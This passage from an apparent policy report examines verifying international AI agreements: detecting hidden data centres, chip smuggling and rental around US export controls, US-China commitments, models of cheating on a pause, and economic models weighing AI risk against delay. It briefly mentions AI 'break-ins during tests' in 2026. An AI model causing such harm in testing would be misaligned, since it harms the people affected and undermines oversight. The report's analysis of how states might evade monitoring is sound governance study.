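Satellites can detect data centres with more than about 10,000 chips, provided nobody tries to hide them. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below that. They think that if a state did try to hide a site, outsiders could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

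Electricity records could narrow the search for data centres, which use power steadily day and night, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and many ordinary businesses use that much power.

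### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes a process that starts with each developer declaring which models it trained and with what data and code. Inspectors then check the declaration.

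Inspectors could repeat a randomly chosen part of a declared training run on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether it gives the recorded result. They could also compare the declared work with the electricity used. If a data centre drew enough power for 100 units of computing and its declarations covered only 70, its operator would have to explain the other 30.

Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence:

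| Source of evidence | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A log of each chip's work | Unsolved technical problems, suppliers that a rival may not trust |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Both sides must examine and trust the device |
| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated training runs | Computing that nobody declared | Someone might fake code and data to pass the test |
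| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false records | Few may know, and those few may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictory accounts | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Any of these | Hard to prove to others without exposing the source |

The first three could address the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a device could compare the records confidentially and report only whether they match. But many of these devices don't exist yet or haven't been thoroughly tested, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until engineers make substantial progress. A cable tap would also be well suited to spying, so both sides would have to vet it.

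The other three need little new technology, so governments could use them first. Suppose each has a 40% chance of exposing a violation in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%. But all three depend on people who know the secret, and the Soviet programme gives reason to fear that a state could defeat all three at once by keeping those people loyal and isolated. The combined chance could then be little better than 40%.

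### Algorithms and small sites

A better algorithm can let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips, but it leaves no physical sign such as extra power use. It may exist only in a few researchers' notes, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists to find it, as Barnett feared.

Better algorithms also make hidden data centres more useful. If the computing power needed for a given result kept halving every nine months, as in the image-recognition estimate that Barnett cited, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in five years. A site with 1,000 chips would need one month instead of eight years, and a site that small would probably not be recognisable in satellite images. MIRI's draft agreement already limits training to 10^24 operations, partly to allow for such progress. But a lower limit gives inspectors many more places to check.

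Developers are also learning to spread a training run across several sites with slower connections between them, so ten sites of 1,000 chips each might partly replace one large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines data centres under the sea and notes that nobody had seriously studied whether outsiders could detect them.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail as the limit falls. This makes early registration valuable. If every new chip is registered when it leaves the factory, inspectors have to search only for chips made before the agreement began, which gradually become obsolete.

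### How Chinese companies get restricted chips

American chip controls are an ongoing test of how well a government can track chips without the other side's help. The United States imposed the controls without China's agreement. A Chinese company that obtains a restricted chip may therefore break American law, but it doesn't violate an agreement between the two countries, and American inspectors can't demand to see its data centres. An agreement would presumably give them more access.

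Smuggling is one form of evasion. Grunewald and Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The lowest estimate would fill one data centre of the smallest size that satellites can reliably recognise, while the highest would fill several very large ones.

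Renting computing power has been easier than smuggling chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the best American chips after the United States stopped their sale to China. Data centres in those countries could sell computing power to Chinese customers, apparently within the law.

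The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began as part of a Chinese gaming business, shows how long it can take to act on a suspicion. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that the company bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, a figure from Bloomberg's review of trade records, and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, $4.6 billion would buy more than 100,000 chips.

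American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and a month later Nvidia stopped selling to the company, according to Raj in *Explained*. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, at least 22 months after the investigation began. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has not charged the company.

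Megaspeed says it has obeyed the law. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Alibaba, whose Singapore unit Commerce blacklisted on the same day, denies ever diverting restricted chips. The case therefore doesn't prove smuggling, but it does show that officials can know a suspect's name, have access to its supplier's records and still take years to decide what happened. Part of the delay was a choice, since the Treasury had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months.

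### The November rule on rented computing

The rule that Commerce issued on 16 November 2026 is meant to close the gap. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a Chinese-owned customer more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, and also covers chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to such a customer.

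The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations but only about 40 days to perform 10^24. The rule should therefore prevent Chinese companies from renting enough chips in one place to train a frontier model, but still let them rent enough for smaller models.

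Enforcement depends on the records suppliers are expected to keep of how each data centre checks its customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. Suppliers must also treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A customer could still hide behind a chain of companies, and the United States spent more than a year looking into who owns Megaspeed. A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of several data centres that appear unconnected. The rule would count those chips together if they worked on the same model, but someone would first have to notice that they did.

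The rule may also face a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had earlier said its regulations did not cover selling computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. The department now maintains that its rules have forbidden such rentals to Chinese companies since 2023.

Help from other governments may matter as much as a rule's wording. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, and says it will tell them not to serve blacklisted companies. An international agreement would need the same help from every country with large data centres, including those that have not signed it.

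### Did the controls slow China or spur it?

The demand for smuggled and rented chips suggests that the controls have hindered Chinese companies, since they would have little reason to take the risk if they could buy equally good chips at home. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

China also appears to be replacing American chips. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later halted shipments of its H200, they report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI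 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending his government's policy, however, and buyers may also hesitate to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off again.

It is hard to say how much of this effort the controls caused. China set up a large national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the broad American controls of October 2022. It would have tried to make advanced chips anyway, but the controls gave Chinese developers a strong reason to buy chips they might otherwise have considered too slow.

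Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones, but this doesn't show that chip controls failed, because without them Chinese models might have been even closer or ahead. Chinese developers also learn from American models, which chip controls don't prevent. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, while halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9. The inputs are assumptions, but they illustrate why a policy aimed only at chips might delay a follower only slightly.

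If the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry, they would also make a later agreement harder to verify. Counting new chips is easy while almost all of them come from a few factories in friendly countries. If China made its own in large numbers, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, which Beijing could refuse.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes both commitments from a White House fact sheet, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry announced them too. Neither commitment limits what a country may build. After the summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going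 to be putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up American technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The incident channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

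Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting mentions this agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but does not specify any.

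| Commitment | In writing? | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on risks and benefits | Yes, from both governments | Yes, by attending |
| Channel for incidents | Yes, from both governments | Whether someone answers, but not whether they report everything |
| Humans in military decisions | No | Not by any method that either side has announced |
| "Minimum guardrails" | No published terms | No |

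Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and probably employ technical staff to do it. The FRONTIER Act would create a reporting duty in the United States, but Congress has not passed it. Governments may also keep quiet about an incident if describing it would reveal what their systems can do.

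The promise to keep a human involved in military decisions is the hardest to check. Inspectors would have to examine the software that controls weapons, and Coe and Vaynman expect a state to refuse that access. A state could also remove the human with a software update after the inspectors had left. The promise may still be useful if both governments want to keep it, since neither gains much from a war that a machine starts by mistake.

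These modest commitments could still prepare for stricter ones. If the two governments exchanged accurate reports about accidents, each would have some evidence of the other's honesty before relying on it for anything important. They would also need to agree on far more intrusive checks before either could trust the other to pause.

### How soon would inspectors have to find a breach?

An agreement can survive some cheating if the other parties can respond before the cheater gains a decisive lead. The two states that chose again every quarter had about two years to notice cheating, but only because the victim could always resume the race on equal terms.

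Gan models cheating on an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind it to stop improving their AI models. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the original six-month lag because about four-fifths of the follower's progress had come from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap narrows.

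During the pause, however, both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up faster, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed:

| Months since the pause began | Months a secret programme needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

A ten-month delay in discovering a breach would be short enough at the start of the pause but too long a year later. The leader also needs time to confirm the evidence, decide what to do and restart its own work, so inspectors have less time than the table shows.

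Even uncertain detection can deter cheating. Gan assumes that a country gains 2.5 points if both sides keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if the other side catches it in time and the race resumes. A country that cheats therefore risks losing 1.5 points for the chance to gain an extra 0.7, so it does better by keeping the agreement once the chance of timely detection exceeds about 32%.

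This might not reassure a government, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed two times out of three. To catch 90% of breaches within 12 months, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires. In the example, that would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement. The most monitoring that both would pay for would catch about half of breaches in that time.

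As the time available to catch a breach shrinks, the parties must monitor more intensively to have the same chance of catching it. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than they are willing to pay after about 19 months, when a secret programme needs less than 6.9 months to catch up. Halving the cost would extend the 19 months to about 32, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. A two-month delay in responding to a breach would shorten the 19 months to 11.

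Rivals of similar strength have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and neither country would pay for that much at Gan's baseline cost.

The parties could make the agreement last longer by slowing the growth of computing power. In the model, the agreement lasts only 11 months if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, so limiting chip production should extend it. The same limit would reduce the hardware overhang. Joint safety research would also help by making the agreement more valuable to both countries. If both sides put in equal and verified effort, the agreement in Gan's example lasts about 25 months instead of 19.

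All these figures depend on judgements that nobody can yet test, and two assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that simply overtaking a paused rival is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only that level mattered, inspectors would have much more time to detect cheating.

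The second is that the leader would actually restart after discovering a breach. Gan takes many of the inputs from a scenario in which racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If racing were that dangerous, the leader would at first prefer to let the follower cheat, so the threat to resume the race would not deter cheating until safety research had reduced the danger. In that case, the agreement works only between about the sixth and the tenth month of the pause.

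Based on the main version's figures, inspectors would have to find a breach within a few months for the other side to respond before a lead becomes decisive. The American government began investigating Megaspeed at least 22 months before blacklisting it. Inspectors with a right of entry should be faster, but only if the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a breach and who decides.

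## How the costs compare with the harms prevented

Any government that adopts or rejects a limit on AI has guessed, at least implicitly, the net result of the limit's effects on danger, concentration and delay.

### Adding up one rule

Adding these effects requires a common unit, and a convenient one is the percentage point of catastrophe. A side effect costs half a point if people would accept an extra 0.5% chance of catastrophe to avoid it. The calculation has five inputs:

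- *N*: the chance of catastrophe with no rule
- *C*: the chance if everyone complies
- *F*: the chance if a careless party defects
- *d*: the probability of such a defection
- *S*: the side costs, meaning concentration, delayed benefits and compliance, each multiplied by its own probability

The benefit of the rule is then *N* − (1 − *d*)*C* − *dF* − *S*.

In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 5% without the rule, 3% if everyone complies and 6% if a careless party defects. If the probability of defection is *d*, then ignoring side costs, the chance of catastrophe with the rule is 3% plus *d* times three percentage points. When *d* is one in three, the chance is 4%, a fifth lower than without the rule. When *d* is two in three, the chance is 5%, the same as without the rule, so the rule helps only if defection is less likely than that.

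Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the rule permanently leaves the most powerful AI in a few hands, and that this would be a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. This adds expected harm equal to a 0.5-percentage-point increase in the risk of catastrophe, whether or not anyone defects. The limit on defection then falls from about 67% to 50%. If the rule also delays useful products, and that harm is equal to another 0.3 points, the limit falls to 40%.

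### Which guesses matter most

The highest tolerable probability of defection is (*N* − *C* − *S*) ÷ (*F* − *C*). The table starts from the version of the example with concentration but no delay and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Rule helps if defection is less likely than |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Danger without the rule is 4%, not 5% | 17% |
| Danger with full compliance is 4%, not 3% | 25% |
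| Danger after a defection is 8%, not 6% | 30% |
| Danger after a defection is 4.5%, not 6% | 100% |
| Side costs are 1 point, not 0.5 | 33% |

The fifth row matters most for the argument about partial pauses. If a rule that only some developers obey still makes the world a little safer than no rule, there is much less reason to fear defection. Belrose and Gan disagree about whether *F* is above or below *N*, which can decide the whole question. Belrose expects a partial pause to make things worse, while in Gan's model one laboratory's restraint slows the others slightly.

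The overall size of the danger matters when the rule has side costs. If all three chances of catastrophe were ten times smaller and there were no side costs, the limit would still be two in three. But with half a point of side costs, the rule would do more harm than good even if everyone complied, because it would remove only 0.2 points of danger. If the three chances were instead ten times larger, the same side costs would lower the limit only slightly, to 65%. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can therefore reasonably object to a compliance burden that someone more worried would consider trivial.

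Making a rule stricter also changes several inputs at once. It usually lowers the danger if everyone complies, but it worsens the rule's side effects and gives each party more reason to defect.

### Spreading a new technology slowly

Economists and philosophers have modelled the losses from delay in more detail, though the three main analyses leave out defection. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be harmful.

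In the model, each industry uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new one will lead to a disaster. If it does, the industries using it suffer damage that grows with the technology's power, and some of them cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming. In the main example, that chance starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance that one is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40.

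The best policy is to let the least dangerous industries adopt the new technology early and make the others wait for more evidence. The example assumes that damage is between one and five times an industry's output and that half the industries can't go back to the old technology. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

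A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. A more powerful technology does more damage in a disaster. Also, when growth is high, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. If the damage is small compared with output, the result reverses, and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few industries use the technology. They defend this as a simplification but acknowledge that early use might teach society how to use the technology safely, which would favour some experiments. Their model also concerns adoption, but AI can do harm before any industry adopts it, as the break-ins during tests in the summer of 2026 showed. The figures of 40 and 60 years are therefore a poor guide to how long a pause in training should last. The model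 better supports limits on particular uses.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) considers a harsher gamble, in which AI either makes everyone much richer or kills everyone. Suppose each extra year of advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing everything is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so a 10% gain is worth the risk. If the risk is 2%, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and the gamble is bad from the start.

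When the risk of extinction is 1% a year, how long people should keep taking it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. As they get richer, their lives become worth more to them and further growth adds less, so they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year. If the value of extra consumption falls slowly, this happens after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If it falls somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

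In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. Economists use a number, γ, to measure how fast extra consumption loses value. A higher γ means a faster loss.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lifespans doubled | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

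At a γ of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who already live well gain little from more of it. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, since they don't lose value in the same way and, as Jones explains, longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units".

At a γ of 2 and with no gain in lifespan, the highest acceptable danger is 4.9%, so society should refuse a technology with a 5% danger. The invented rule would make the technology worth adopting by reducing the danger to 3%. If the same technology doubled lifespans, society should accept it even without the rule, though a lower risk would still be better.

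Jones concedes that his extinction probabilities are made up. His models cover whether to use AI and for how long, but they don't allow society to wait while researchers make it safer, which he says may be the better choice. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. According to an August 2025 correction, the code behind his table of pauses contained an error, and a pause was the best choice in some cases after all.

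### The lives lost while waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), makes the strongest case that delay is harmful. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. He deliberately considers only people alive today.

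Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence led to medicine that gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to each life.

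A more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. The table, from a version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on a forum, shows the wait that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy.

| Risk removed by each year's work | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
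| None | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% of what remains | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If the risk falls very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it falls very fast, a short wait is enough.

Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, and one assumption behind them overstates the harm of short delays. To get an average of 40 remaining years, the model assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. But most people alive today are decades from death. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. With a yearly death rate of 1%, which allows for ageing, his formula gives a wait of more than eight years where the table gives eight months. It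 still gives no wait at a starting risk of 5% if each year's work removes only a tenth of the danger.

Critics object to the whole approach of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent. In the forum discussion, one commenter said the calculation assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it in support of acceleration anyway. The reply was that concern for existing people may be one part of a more complex moral view, and is worth studying separately. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not imply any particular policy, because real pauses have effects it leaves out, such as defection and overhang.

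### Why the answers differ

The models' results differ partly because the models address different questions, but also because they are based on different values. For example, they imply different answers about how long a delay would be worth accepting to cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 3%.

| Assumptions | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's, with no discounting | 10 months |
| Bostrom's, with later years discounted at 3% a year | 11 months |
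| Bostrom's, but with today's death rate of 0.75% | 3 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts, and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction a year | 21 years |

The last row follows Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), with an invented figure for dangers other than AI. If future generations count and there could be very many of them, the main risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. This view still doesn't justify waiting forever. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

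Counting future people can also support taking a larger risk. Jones considers a society that cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present. At a γ of 2, if AI brings unlimited consumption but not longer lives, this concern for the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same concern raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. In this version, longer lives also make the population grow permanently faster. Jones offers a simpler version in which the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long. In that case, a society that doesn't discount the future at all should accept a risk of up to 50%.

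The discount rate barely changes the table because the risk there is small, but for large risks it can determine whether launching is worthwhile. With no discounting, Bostrom's formula favours launching at once over never launching at any risk below 97%. At a 3% discount rate the limit is about 44%, because most of the extra 1,400 years come too late to count for much.

On any of these views, a long wait is justified only if it makes AI safer or shows how dangerous AI is. Gan assumes that a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the danger, while Acemoglu and Lensman assume that time only reveals whether a danger exists. Evidence on how fast safety research reduces risk would resolve more of this disagreement than another argument about discount rates, at least among people who agree on the size of the risk.

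### Harms without a common unit

Converting every harm into points of catastrophe is hardest for losses such as political freedom. Acemoglu and Lensman measure the damage disinformation does to democracy in units of output, so in their model enough extra goods can make up for any amount of that damage. Many people would reject that exchange however many goods they were offered. Jones's model similarly treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same, but he notes that many people feel extinction is worse.

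A government can sometimes decide without settling such questions by working out how bad a harm would have to be to change the answer. If the probability of defection is 20%, the invented rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 3.6%, a gain of 1.4 percentage points. Suppose its only other effect is a 1% chance of lasting rule by a few companies. That outcome would have to be 1.4 times as bad as the catastrophe to cancel the gain, and few people who take the catastrophe to mean extinction would say it is. If the chance were 10%, the outcome would need to be only 14% as bad as the catastrophe, and many people would think it at least that bad.

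People who refuse to trade freedom for safety can still use part of the calculation. They can rule out any policy that requires powers they find unacceptable, such as permanent surveillance of scientists, and compare the rest. But freedom may also be at risk without a given policy, so only the risk that the policy adds counts against it.

### Who pays

A rule whose benefits exceed its costs can still be unfair, because the people who pay for it are often not the people it protects. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that developers pay first for measures that prevent harm, and usually pass the cost on to customers. If the law only compensates people afterwards, the victims bear the loss first. They may then need a lawyer to recover anything, and many losses are too small to justify a lawsuit, even if they add up to a large total. A cheap audit might therefore be fairer than a right to sue, even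 if the two cost society the same.

Delay harms some people far more than others. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best launch date moves earlier. Jones likewise expects poor people to be more willing to gamble, because they gain more from extra consumption. Both arguments assume that the benefits would reach the poor. A new treatment that only rich countries could afford for its first 20 years would do little for an elderly patient in a poor country, who would still share the risk of a catastrophe.

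Legal risk can also hurt patients by discouraging new products. Galasso and Luo (cited in Gans 2024) found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Some patients presumably went without implants that companies would otherwise have developed. But patents are only a rough measure of useful products, and stricter liability may also have prevented some injuries.

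### Five kinds of rule

The same calculation can compare different types of rule. All the figures below are invented. The chance of catastrophe without any rule is again 5%, and the harms each rule causes are expressed in percentage points of catastrophe risk.

| Rule | Danger if all comply | Danger if someone defects | Side costs | Helps if defection is less likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | 4.8% | 5% | 0.02 | 90% |
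| Independent audits | 4.4% | 5% | 0.12 | 80% |
| Licences | 3.8% | 5.3% | 0.5 | 47% |
| Limits on open release | 4.5% | 5% | 0.35 | 30% |
| A year's international pause | 2% | 6.5% | 1.2 | 40% |

A duty to publish safety plans and report incidents prevents little harm by itself, but it is also unlikely to do much damage. A company that ignores it gains almost no advantage, and an exemption for small developers removes most of the cost. The duty also produces information that improves later decisions, a benefit the table doesn't include.

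Audits can prevent more harm, but they cost more. If an auditor reports a serious fault and the company releases the model anyway, the audit has added a cost without preventing any harm. Bostrom models safety tests and finds that the best policy is to launch early if a system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing, which works better than setting a date in advance. He adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on them.

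Licences give officials that power to act, so they could reduce the danger further. But the officials have to predict harms before they happen, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that this is hard for a technology with so many uses and can lead to overly broad rules. Licensing also has a larger effect on concentration, and is easier to justify for a few models that could cause sudden, irreversible harm than for ordinary products, where a court can deal with the damage later. Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports a narrower version, in which the government keeps the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough and leaves the others free to use it. A single tax on all users couldn't do this if the most dangerous uses were also the most profitable.

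For limits on open release, defection means someone else publishes an equally capable model. This is close to certain as long as Chinese developers keep publishing, so on these figures a limit in one country does more harm than good. The conclusion could change for a model useful for building biological weapons, if nobody else had published one as capable.

The pause offers the largest gain and the largest loss. If everyone complies, the pause gains 1.8 points after side costs, and audits gain 0.48. If someone defects, the pause loses 2.7 points, and audits lose 0.12. If defection is equally likely under both rules, the pause is better only when that likelihood is below about one in three. But defection is probably more likely under a pause, because a defector has more to gain. About 0.75 points of the pause's side costs come from a year's deaths at today's rate, so the side costs would be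 much lower for someone who doubts that AI will soon cure ageing, or who cares mainly about future generations.

The type of pause matters too. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its head start for extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, though an exemption for national security could move the work into the military. A worldwide ban with strict inspections would avoid some of that danger, but it could easily become permanent. Even without a formal extension, it might continue because the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

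He would therefore move quickly towards powerful AI and pause briefly just before its full release, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could then study the actual system, and he expects them to make the fastest progress in the first weeks and months. But a late pause is also the easiest to exploit, because by then every leading country would have a great deal of computing power that it could use for a secret programme. A late pause may therefore gain the most safety per month, but only if, before the pause begins, the parties have built the means to detect cheating.
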